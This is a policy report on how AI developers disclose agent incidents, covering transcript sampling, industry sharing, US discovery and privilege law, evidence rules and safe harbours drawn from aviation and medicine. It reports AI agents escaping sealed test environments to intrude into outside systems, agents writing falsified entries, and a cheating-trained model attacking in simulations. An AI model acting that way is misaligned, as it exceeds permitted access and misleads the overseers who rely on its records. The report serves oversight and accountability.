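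Transcripts allow closer checking, but it matters who selects them. To its credit, Anthropic released the run that worried it most, but readers still can't check what it says about the others. A random sample would prevent an operator from choosing flattering examples, but it would be a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first review found six intruding runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Random samples are better for common behaviour, like the falsified entries that METR found in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. For serious incidents, the operator should publish every known run, with redactions where necessary.

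Future transcripts may reveal less. Blumenthal (2026) cites warnings from safety researchers that changes to the chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, could make investigations like METR's harder.

Aggregate counts can look more precise than they are. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic could plant a few hundred realistic examples among the transcripts and publish the proportion the scan detects.

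A count also depends on what the operator recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled both the filters and the logging of flagged messages. A count of the logged flags would have been much too low. Anthropic had a model search what people had written in those chats, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 produced by Anthropic's own teams.

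Public incident databases cover many companies, so they are more useful for finding cases and noticing patterns than for explaining any one case. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary and a warning not to treat the information as the OECD's official view. Such databases also miss incidents that companies keep quiet. Operators could make entries more useful by submitting the model version, the dates, the type of system affected and a link to the full report.

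If the evidence has to stay private, an operator can still publish the opinion of someone who has seen it. Anthropic did this with a 2025 risk report. METR and an internal review team saw evidence that was not in the published version, and both agreed with the company's assessment of the risk level but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Readers could therefore learn where informed reviewers disagreed with the company, even though they could not check the evidence.

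### What should developers tell each other?

Other developers need a description of the failure and a way to test their own agents for the same behaviour. They seldom need the names of affected outsiders or of the staff who missed an alert. They also need the information sooner than the public does, because they may be running the same test that week.

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The agreement doesn't automatically cover smaller developers, testing companies such as Irregular, or businesses that deploy agents built on other companies' models.

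Little is publicly known about how members used the agreement in 2026. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public announcement, so either no useful warning had reached Anthropic through the Forum or nobody had acted on one.

If OpenAI had warned other developers in May, Anthropic might have discovered the open connection in time to prevent at least one intrusion. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, and Casar's second letter dates one of Anthropic's intrusions to a test in June. Once Anthropic started looking in July, it needed only a day to find the first three incidents. But the OpenAI staff who saw the activity did not recognise its importance, so they would have had little reason to alert a competitor. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing to share certain observations automatically, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly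 sealed environment, before anyone has worked out what they mean.

OpenAI's public disclosures helped Anthropic investigate the causes of such behaviour. Anthropic used the published details to build a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models in it, none of which attacked. It also tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. The result comes from a simulation, but it gives other developers a good reason to look for cheating in their own training. Anthropic did not need OpenAI's code or model weights for this work.

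Anthropic has also published advice for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and make sure the task has a solution. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. The advice contains no sensitive detail, and it could spread quickly because some testers work for several developers.

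Contracts can prevent organisations from sharing information even when everyone involved would benefit. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they could find flaws in important software. According to *RELEASE* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), non-disclosure agreements had prevented participants from sharing information about critical flaws found through the project. Anthropic removed the restrictions in May after Gottheimer raised concerns. Developers still have to keep prices, customers and product plans out of these exchanges, partly because competition law restricts what rivals can discuss, but they can warn each other about a faulty test without disclosing any of that.

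Developers should send each other a short warning within days, and publish a fuller account once affected outsiders have had a chance to secure their systems. If they share only in private, university researchers, ordinary businesses and developers outside the Forum will learn nothing. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria could matter most for minor incidents like the visa forms, which no reporting law covered and outsiders might never have noticed.

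## How do lawsuits change what is written down and shared?

An operator can set its own criteria for publishing records, but a lawsuit can force it to hand over records that don't meet them. In an American civil case, such as California's suit against OpenAI, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Companies know this while they investigate an incident, so the prospect of a lawsuit influences what they write down long before anyone sues.

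### What can the other side demand?

A party can ask its opponent for documents, send it written questions to answer under oath, and question its employees under oath. It can also send a subpoena to an organisation outside the case, such as a vendor or an independent investigator. Under the federal rules, it can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. State courts have similar rules.

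A company can't withhold a record from the other side in a lawsuit just because it's confidential or embarrassing. It can ask the judge for a protective order, which typically lets the other side's lawyers and experts use the record but forbids them to publish it. Some of the record may still become public if a party relies on it in court.

After an agent incident, a claimant would probably want the transcripts, monitoring alerts, triage notes and any staff messages about them. Requests can also go beyond the claimant's own injury. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a hacked law firm to give a former client redacted records of how the attack had affected its other clients. An outsider suing an AI developer could use the same reasoning to request records about other outsiders the developer's agents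 had reached.

### When can a company refuse?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice and the answers. It can extend to a technical consultant who, like a translator, puts the client's information into a form the lawyer can use, but courts apply this extension narrowly. If the privilege applies, the other side can't defeat it by showing that it needs the document.

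Work-product protection covers material that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation. It is easier to overcome. The other side can obtain a protected report if it has a substantial need for the report and can't get equivalent information without undue hardship.

Neither doctrine protects the underlying facts. If an agent entered a company's server at 3am, the operator must say so when asked, even if its lawyer was the first person to find out. Logs that a monitoring system makes automatically don't become privileged when somebody emails them to a lawyer. Clark Hill, the law firm in Boasberg's case, refused to explain how it had been attacked, arguing that everything it knew came from its outside lawyers and their consultants, but Boasberg ordered it to answer.

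Handing over logs can make it easier to withhold the analysis of them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) point out in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that claimants who can get event logs and network diagrams will rarely be able to show a substantial need for the report that interprets them.

The company has to prove that the protection applies, and the hardest question is usually why the document exists. After an incident, lawyers need to know whether the company is liable, and engineers need to know how to stop it from happening again, so one report often serves both. For work product, many courts ask whether the company would have produced a substantially similar report even if a lawsuit had been unlikely. For attorney-client privilege, many require legal advice to be the predominant purpose. The tests vary between courts, and Schwarcz and colleagues note that California's state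 courts take a more generous view of communications with mixed purposes.

### Three breach reports that companies had to hand over

Companies have tried to protect investigations of data breaches by having a law firm hire the investigators, but this failed in three well-known cases.

| | Capital One (2020) | Clark Hill (2021) | Rutter's (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of organisation | Bank | Law firm | Convenience-store chain |
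| Who hired the investigator | The bank and its outside law firm jointly hired Mandiant | An outside law firm hired Duff & Phelps | An outside law firm hired Kroll |
| Who received the report | The law firm, then the bank's lawyers, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm | Lawyers, some of the firm's leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | Rutter's, directly from Kroll |
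| Business purpose | Work that Mandiant already did for the bank | Finding the cause and improving security | Finding out whether anyone had taken data, and how much |

Capital One had strong reason to expect litigation when it announced the theft of data on about 100 million customers on 29 July 2019. The first lawsuit arrived the next day, according to the law firm Severson. But Willkie (2020) lists four facts that counted against the bank: Mandiant had a long relationship with it, their new agreement covered the same services as their existing contract, the bank had classed Mandiant's retainer as a "business-critical" expense rather than a legal one, and it had distributed the report widely.

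The bank's accounting weakened its position. According to National Law Review, the bank paid Mandiant first from the retainer under the old contract and then from its cyber budget. It relabelled the cost as a legal expense in December 2019, months after the work began. Proskauer's *Maintaining Privilege and Work Product Protections in Dual-Purpose Legal and Business Investigations* lists the outside recipients as four federal financial regulators and Ernst & Young.

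A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce the report in May 2020. The bank objected, among other things, that he had relied on uses of the report that came after Mandiant wrote it. That argument has some force, since later uses can't change why somebody wrote a document, but a bank that gives a report to four regulators and 50 employees has probably known all along that they would need it. The district judge upheld the order on 25 June (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report*, 2020). Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020) observes that Capital One and its lawyers seemed to have followed standard practice, so the decision alarmed other companies.

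Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, one by its usual security vendor, eSentire, for business purposes, and one by Duff & Phelps only to help the lawyers. An earlier court had accepted such an arrangement from the retailer Target. But Boasberg found no evidence that eSentire had produced findings of its own. Duff & Phelps had arrived at 11.45pm on the third day of the incident, when the attack may still have been under way, and its report included pages of advice on improving security. The engagement letter stated that the consultants' sole purpose was to help the lawyers, but after reading the report privately, Boasberg concluded that they had done much more.

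Rutter's failed to withhold Kroll's report partly because it investigated before it had much reason to expect a lawsuit. Under its contract, Kroll was to establish whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and Rutter's own witness testified that he had not been expecting lawsuits at the time. Kroll also sent the report directly to Rutter's, which the court took as a sign that the report's main purpose wasn't legal.

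Companies sometimes win the right to withhold such records in lawsuits. Experian was allowed to withhold its report in 2017, after keeping the full version from its own incident-response team. In 2021, Marriott was allowed to withhold IBM's documents, even though they included security recommendations, because Marriott's lawyers had hired IBM to help with a specific, limited problem.

### Would OpenAI's advisers be protected?

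OpenAI's August report describes the work of CrowdStrike, a security company, in two ways. In one passage, OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among experts "retained to assist counsel", which favours protecting its work from disclosure in a lawsuit. But in the introduction, OpenAI says it engaged advisers including CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. A company would need that work even if it could never be sued.

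If CrowdStrike wrote a report, a judge would want to see its contract, any earlier contract with OpenAI, the budget that paid for the report and the list of people who read it. OpenAI's decision to name CrowdStrike publicly might count slightly against OpenAI. The insurer Dominion Dental told customers it had hired a "world leading cybersecurity firm", and a court counted that against the insurer in a 2019 case, although most courts haven't mentioned this factor.

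The early records would be hardest to protect. When staff triaged the 27 June alert, they did not know that any outsider would be affected, so they had no lawsuit to prepare for. The same is probably true of the 5 July investigation.

An operator that follows the federal practices on agent incidents will also struggle to claim that it wrote its root-cause analysis because of litigation. The practices call for this analysis after an incident whether or not a lawsuit is likely, so a claimant could cite them as proof that the operator would have written it anyway. A safer approach is to accept that the technical report is an ordinary business record and have lawyers write a separate assessment of liability. The operator then needs to keep the two investigations separate in practice, which Clark Hill did not do.

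### Does sharing a report give up the protection?

A company that shares a privileged document with almost any outsider can waive the privilege and lose its right to withhold the document from others. Work product protection is harder to lose, because a company normally loses it only if it discloses the material to an adversary or makes it much easier for an adversary to obtain.

An affected outsider is a likely claimant, so giving it the lawyers' analysis would probably waive both protections. An operator and its vendor could also become opponents. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, could each blame the other for the open connection. The common-interest doctrine sometimes lets parties share privileged material without waiver, but many courts require a shared legal interest, and a shared wish to fix the software may not be enough.

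Courts disagree about whether a company that gives protected material to a regulator or the police can still withhold it from private claimants. The two best-known data breach cases didn't settle this. In one, Judge Boasberg did not need to decide whether sharing the report with the FBI waived privilege, because he found that the report was not privileged. *Data Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged* (Heuer, 2020) reports that the Capital One court also left open the effect of sharing with regulators. Under some statutes, giving the government certain kinds of report does not waive privilege.

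A confidentiality agreement helps preserve work-product protection because it makes the material less likely to reach an adversary, and it lets the company sue a recipient who leaks. But it can't make an ordinary business report privileged, and it doesn't bind a claimant who subpoenas the recipient. Under the federal rules of evidence, a judge can order that disclosing a document in a case does not waive privilege or work-product protection in that case or any other. Such an order is much stronger than a private agreement, but it requires a pending lawsuit, so it isn't available in the first week after an incident.

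OpenAI's agreement with METR restricted what the public version could quote from the agents' reasoning, but it wouldn't stop a claimant from asking either organisation for the fuller private version. OpenAI could object that the extra passages reveal trade secrets, but judges usually handle that objection with a protective order.

Much of the information a vendor or an affected outsider needs, such as access times and the relevant lines of a transcript, is not privileged because it consists of facts or ordinary records. Fear of waiving privilege is therefore a poor reason to delay a notice.

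### What lawyers' caution does to the record

Many lawyers have responded to these cases by making sure there is less for litigants to find. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* criticises a law firm's blog post that advised companies to consider having no investigative reports, to separate recommendations from findings, and to severely limit who sees any report.

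Schwarcz and colleagues investigated how common and how harmful this is. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found 24 insurers' lists of approved lawyers and contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of them. They also contacted other specialists and people whom interviewees recommended. They asked a common set of questions and counted the lawyers' answers to 24 of them.

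None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. One lawyer received written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One decision, but afterwards received none in at least that share of cases.

When lawyers did allow a report, nearly all of them helped shape its wording. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to write that a server was vulnerable. Some lawyers kept recommendations out of reports because a client might carry out three of nine, then suffer another breach that one of the other six would have prevented.

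Some of the lawyers' concerns are reasonable, because deleting unsupported accusations and sales pitches improves a report. Early theories are often wrong, and one lawyer complained of a preliminary report that accused a client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". Lawyers also suspected that investigators added unnecessary recommendations to sell more services.

But the investigators said that avoiding written reports causes serious problems. Staff who hear complex advice over the telephone may forget it or leave the company. IT managers lose a document they could use to ask for money. One investigator had a list of 7,000 network addresses for a client to block or allow, which was too long to usefully read aloud. Lawyers were also more willing to permit a report when the company had good defences, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented.

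Lawyers' caution also slowed investigations. Some lawyers required investigators to route requests for information through them, and one investigator warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while they waited. Others hired a new security company after a breach to strengthen their claim to privilege, even though it had to learn the client's systems from scratch. Insurers almost never received written findings. One broker described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't let insurers keep copies or take photographs.

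The interviews can't show how often any of this happens across all breaches, or prove that Capital One caused it. The researchers chose people with relevant expertise rather than a random sample, and many of the lawyers depended on insurers for work. They did not interview companies' internal lawyers. Early participants were uncomfortable with being recorded, so one researcher took notes instead, and the team later sent participants a summary to check. The estimates of 5% and 75% each come from one person's memory. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to test the findings, but it draws on the same 69 interviews.

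The study is still good evidence that experienced lawyers discourage written analysis, because many of them said so. It is weaker evidence that this leads to more breaches, which nobody measured. It also covers breaches by human attackers, not by agents. An agent's transcript exists whether or not a lawyer permits a report, so the basic facts of an agent incident should be harder to lose. But without a written analysis, an engineer would struggle to learn much from transcripts as long as those from July 2026.

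OpenAI's technical report doesn't fit the pattern well, since it was detailed despite an obvious risk of lawsuits. But OpenAI was under intense public pressure. CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020, and most of those would never have attracted as much attention. An ordinary business whose agent damages a customer's files may face little pressure to publish anything.

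### Are prompts and outputs discoverable?

Using AI to analyse an incident creates another set of records. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the July transcripts, and a claimant could take an interest in every question they asked and every answer they received. An answer that wrongly blamed the operator might be particularly awkward to explain.

American law is unsettled on which AI records parties must disclose in a lawsuit. Wallace and Burnett, in *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*, write that courts have ordered parties to produce prompts, outputs, account information and testing documents when they were relevant to a claim or defence. Other courts have protected prompts that lawyers wrote. Courts have also disagreed about whether information loses its protection when someone enters it into an outside company's AI tool.

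In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in California decided in 2024 that prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT were protected from disclosure because they revealed the lawyers' thinking. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a criminal defendant could not withhold material he had created with Claude without instructions from his lawyers. An engineer who asks a public chatbot to explain a suspicious log is closer to Heppner's position than to that of the lawyers in *Tremblay*.

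Wallace and Burnett, who write for a company that sells incident-management software, recommend that lawyers direct the work, using tools that the organisation controls and that keep data for a limited time. The first two suggestions are sensible, but a short retention period is risky once a company expects a lawsuit, because deleting the prompts could then count as destroying evidence. Deleting them would also prevent anyone from checking how the AI reached its conclusions.

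### What could a jury see?

Evidence that a company must disclose is not always admissible at trial. Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. However, a company's own statements are admissible when its opponent uses them, including official publications and most statements by employees about their work.

OpenAI concedes in its August report that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A claimant could show a jury this sentence and the triage note of 27 June. OpenAI couldn't automatically use its own report to prove its innocence, because the exception applies only to statements offered by the other side.

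The company might instead rely on the exception for business records. It covers records that someone with knowledge of an event made at about the time it happened, as a regular part of the business, unless there is reason to distrust them. Routine monitoring logs fit this exception well, but a report prepared for a lawsuit does not, because its author has a motive to slant it. The US Supreme Court excluded a railway's accident report on similar grounds in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). A company that persuades a court that its report is work product is therefore likely to have trouble using it as a business record.

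Judges generally don't treat a machine's automatic output as hearsay, because no person made the statement. Whether this applies to an agent's chain of thought is a newer question. The text reads like testimony about the agent's reasons, but nobody can question the agent under oath.

The party offering a log must also show that it is genuine. Since 2017, federal courts have accepted a qualified person's written certificate for records produced by an electronic process or copies identified by a hash, so an engineer needn't always testify in person. The other side must get notice and a chance to object. Tamper-evident logs would make such certificates easier to support, though the other side could still argue that the entries are false.

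Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant can't use a safety measure that a company took after an incident to prove that the company was negligent. Without this rule, companies might delay repairs for fear that juries would treat them as confessions. The claimant can use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if the company denies this. The rule doesn't stop claimants from obtaining records of the measure in discovery, and many courts don't apply the rule to an investigation of what went wrong. A judge might therefore exclude evidence that OpenAI installed better monitoring but admit its analysis of why the old monitoring failed.

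In August 2025, the federal judiciary also published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, for comment. If a party offered an AI system's conclusions without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. It would probably cover an AI-written summary of 1,300 transcripts, but not a server's record of when somebody logged in. On the judiciary's normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

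### When must a company stop deleting records?

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. Its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep certain records and turn off any automatic deletion that would affect them.

If a company loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the other side can't replace them, a federal judge can order measures to repair any disadvantage, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it, only if there is proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the information. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

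Rebuilding Artifactory on 6 July probably did not break this duty, because the intrusion into Hugging Face had not yet begun. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. A claimant would ask whether that storage still contains any of the agents' messages that disappeared from the working system.

OpenAI's position changed on 20 July, when it linked its agents to an attack on another company. In its initial response, it wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding a cluster. This was a reasonable way to remove intruders, but it could have destroyed evidence on any machine that staff had not copied first. OpenAI did preserve some important evidence, including the files on Organization 1's service and the research model. An operator should decide in advance who will copy a machine before anyone cleans it, because responders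 won't want to wait for a lawyer during an incident.

### The fight over ChatGPT logs

Preserving every record can harm people who have nothing to do with a case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that it reproduced their work. They worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those conversations.

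On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered users around the world who had never heard of the case, some of whom had told ChatGPT about their health or relationships. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt. OpenAI objected, but the order stayed in force until 26 September, and even after that the company had to keep what it had already saved.

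In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying information about users from 20 million conversations and give them to the publishers. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. It offered to search the sample and hand over only those. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

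The publishers had a reasonable argument for the full sample. To estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles, they needed to see conversations in which it didn't, and they had no reason to trust OpenAI to choose the search terms. Removing names reduced the risk to users, and a protective order limited who could read the conversations, but a long personal conversation can still identify someone without names. The earlier order to save all deleted chats is harder to defend, because a random sample could have answered much the same question while intruding far less on users' privacy.

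A similar conflict could arise over an agent that handles thousands of customers' email. A claimant may need its logs, but a hold on every log would also preserve the private messages of people the agent never harmed. The operator can reduce the problem by tagging each run with an identifier and separating the logs of relevant runs early. It can then propose a narrow hold before a judge imposes a broad one. OpenAI's records from July were less sensitive because they came from tests, though some contained outsiders' credentials.

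### How is the EU different?

In most EU countries, each side mainly presents its own evidence, and a judge may order the other side to produce particular documents. This is narrower than American discovery, so a European operator has less reason to fear that a candid internal report will reach a private claimant, though regulators can still demand it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some claimants to obtain evidence from companies. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company rebuts this. Only individuals can claim, and only for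 certain kinds of harm, such as injury or damage to private property, so Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive to obtain OpenAI's logs.

European companies can't always rely on privilege as American ones do. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that, in EU competition investigations, privilege doesn't cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. National rules vary. The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so a company that keeps Europeans' conversations for an American lawsuit may have to justify this to a European regulator.

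## Does legal protection make incident reports more candid?

An incident report that helps other developers can also help people sue or prosecute the company that wrote it, so a cautious company may not write one. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity by limiting how plaintiffs and prosecutors can use such reports.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

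The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect reports of such near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's admission that this enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA, which can't punish pilots, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. Anyone can send it a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

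The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA removes names from reports. NASA stamps the strip containing the reporter's details and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that analysts may telephone the reporter with questions before removing these details, and that NASA eventually destroys the original report.

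The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them for enforcement. It can still act if it learns of a violation in another way, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

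NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. An AI version of this system would therefore suit a report about the agent that failed to reach the internet on 8 May 2026, but not one about the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Air-accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that doesn't regulate airlines, investigates accidents to find their causes. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, inspect records, and examine and test wreckage. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to 10 years. METR, by contrast, could only ask OpenAI for more transcripts.

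The NTSB relies on the companies involved because it is small. NTSB's *The Party System* says that about 400 employees handle roughly 2,000 aviation cases and 500 other transport accidents a year. The board invites airlines, manufacturers and others with useful expertise to help establish the facts as "parties" to the investigation. Parties can't send lawyers or anyone representing claimants or insurers, according to the NTSB's form for parties. Only the board analyses the facts and decides the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). OpenAI supplied data and explanations in August much as a party would, but it could also redact the investigators' report.

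No part of the board's accident report may be used in a lawsuit for damages. The regulations in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* apply this ban only to the report that contains the board's conclusions, including the probable cause. Courts may admit the investigators' separate factual reports. A claimant can therefore prove what happened to the aircraft and hire an expert to argue why it happened, but can't tell the jury that the board blamed the airline.

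The safest approach is to put the facts and the conclusions in separate documents from the start. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case where the court struck out the board's report and parts of an expert's statement, despite the argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

The board writes its own reports, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on itself. American railways are a closer comparison because they must report their own accidents to the government. The U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars anyone from using those reports in a damages suit over the accident. Injured passengers can still sue, and can obtain evidence of the same facts from other records.

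### Hospitals

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies reports from many hospitals. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to such an organisation, the organisation's own analyses, and the hospital's deliberations within its reporting system. Claimants normally can't obtain this material or use it as evidence. In a criminal case, a judge can allow its use after reviewing it privately, but only if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

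Medical, billing, discharge and other original records remain open to discovery, as does any information that exists separately from the reporting system. A hospital can't protect a medical record by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose, the patient's lawyer can question the nurse under oath and obtain the chart, but not the hospital's later memo explaining that two drugs with similar labels were stored side by side.

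Reports that another law requires are harder to classify. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not withhold incident reports required by state law, even though the hospital had put them in its patient safety system. A similar dispute could arise over AI if one law requires a root-cause analysis and another protects analyses that developers prepare voluntarily. A court may decide that the required analysis has no protection. Lawmakers should settle whether it does when they write the safe harbour.

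### Does protection increase reporting?

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000. People have kept using this confidential system for decades, but we can't tell from these counts how many would have reported without protection. The main protections were already in place when the numbers were low, so other changes, such as electronic filing and airlines forwarding copies from their internal systems, probably explain much of the growth.

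Denmark provides a better comparison because its rules changed suddenly. In 2001, it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from penalties if they reported their mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law. Fear of punishment had probably suppressed many reports. But the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so the whole increase can't be attributed to protection.

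A company-level scheme in American business aviation suggests how much regulators would otherwise miss. The Air Charter Safety Foundation received 760 reports about 432 events in the first half of 2026. It classed 703 of the reports, or about 93%, as "sole-source", which generally means that the regulator had no other evidence of the event. But some of the reporters might have come forward anyway.

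The hospital evidence is less encouraging. In January 2012, the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Of all the harmful events, about 62% were ones staff did not think they needed to report. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported that time.

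Even if fear of punishment explained every case in that last group, removing that fear would have raised the share of events captured to only about 39%. Legal protection does little to get an event reported when nobody recognises it as an incident. AI developers have the same problem, as Anthropic's late discovery of the false police tip showed.

The 2012 study doesn't test the 2005 Act, however, because the Act's main regulations took effect only in January 2009. In a 2025 report on patients hospitalised in October 2018, the inspector general found that hospitals had captured only about half of harmful events, up from 14% in the earlier study. The increase is large, but the studies covered different samples a decade apart, and hospitals had changed in many other ways. Protection was also far from universal. In 2019, the inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a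 patient safety organisation, and that uncertainty about the legal protections was one of the difficulties.

None of these numbers measures candour, since a hospital could report every error but omit the embarrassing details. Candour would be easier to measure for AI agents, because an inspector could compare a random sample of developers' reports with the transcripts and triage notes behind them. Doing this before and after a safe harbour began would give lawmakers better evidence of its effect on candour than aviation or medicine has produced in decades.

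The evidence supports protecting individuals who fear punishment for honest mistakes. The evidence for protecting companies that fear lawsuits is much weaker. The interviews with breach lawyers suggest that these companies write less down, but they don't show that a safe harbour would change this.

### Is the 2015 cybersecurity law still in force?

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical information about cyber threats and defences with each other or the government. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Act was in force in November 2026 but due to expire on 11 December. Whether it applies after that date depends on whether Congress has renewed it.

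The law originally expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks and utilities are among those asking lawmakers to keep the extension.

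While the law is in force, it provides several protections for companies that follow its rules:

- They face limited liability for the act of sharing, and sharing does not waive legal privilege.
- Members of the public can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests (Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*).
- Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law, and the government must treat commercial information as confidential (Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026)).
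- Regulators face restrictions on how they use the information (Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*).

The antitrust exemption could be particularly useful to AI developers, since they are rivals. But the law does not excuse the conduct that caused an incident. If OpenAI shared technical details of the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face couldn't sue OpenAI for sharing them but could still sue over the break-in.

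The law also gives little protection to reports about a model's behaviour. A report about the visa applications, for example, would be unlikely to qualify because they involved no attack on a computer system.

The lapses were a small test of whether companies stop sharing when they lose legal protection. Lawyers writing for Mondaq warned in 2025 that the lapse might discourage sharing, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the effect appears to have been limited. This is only weak evidence against the need for protection, because the first lapse lasted about six weeks and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law.

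### What would an AI safe harbour protect?

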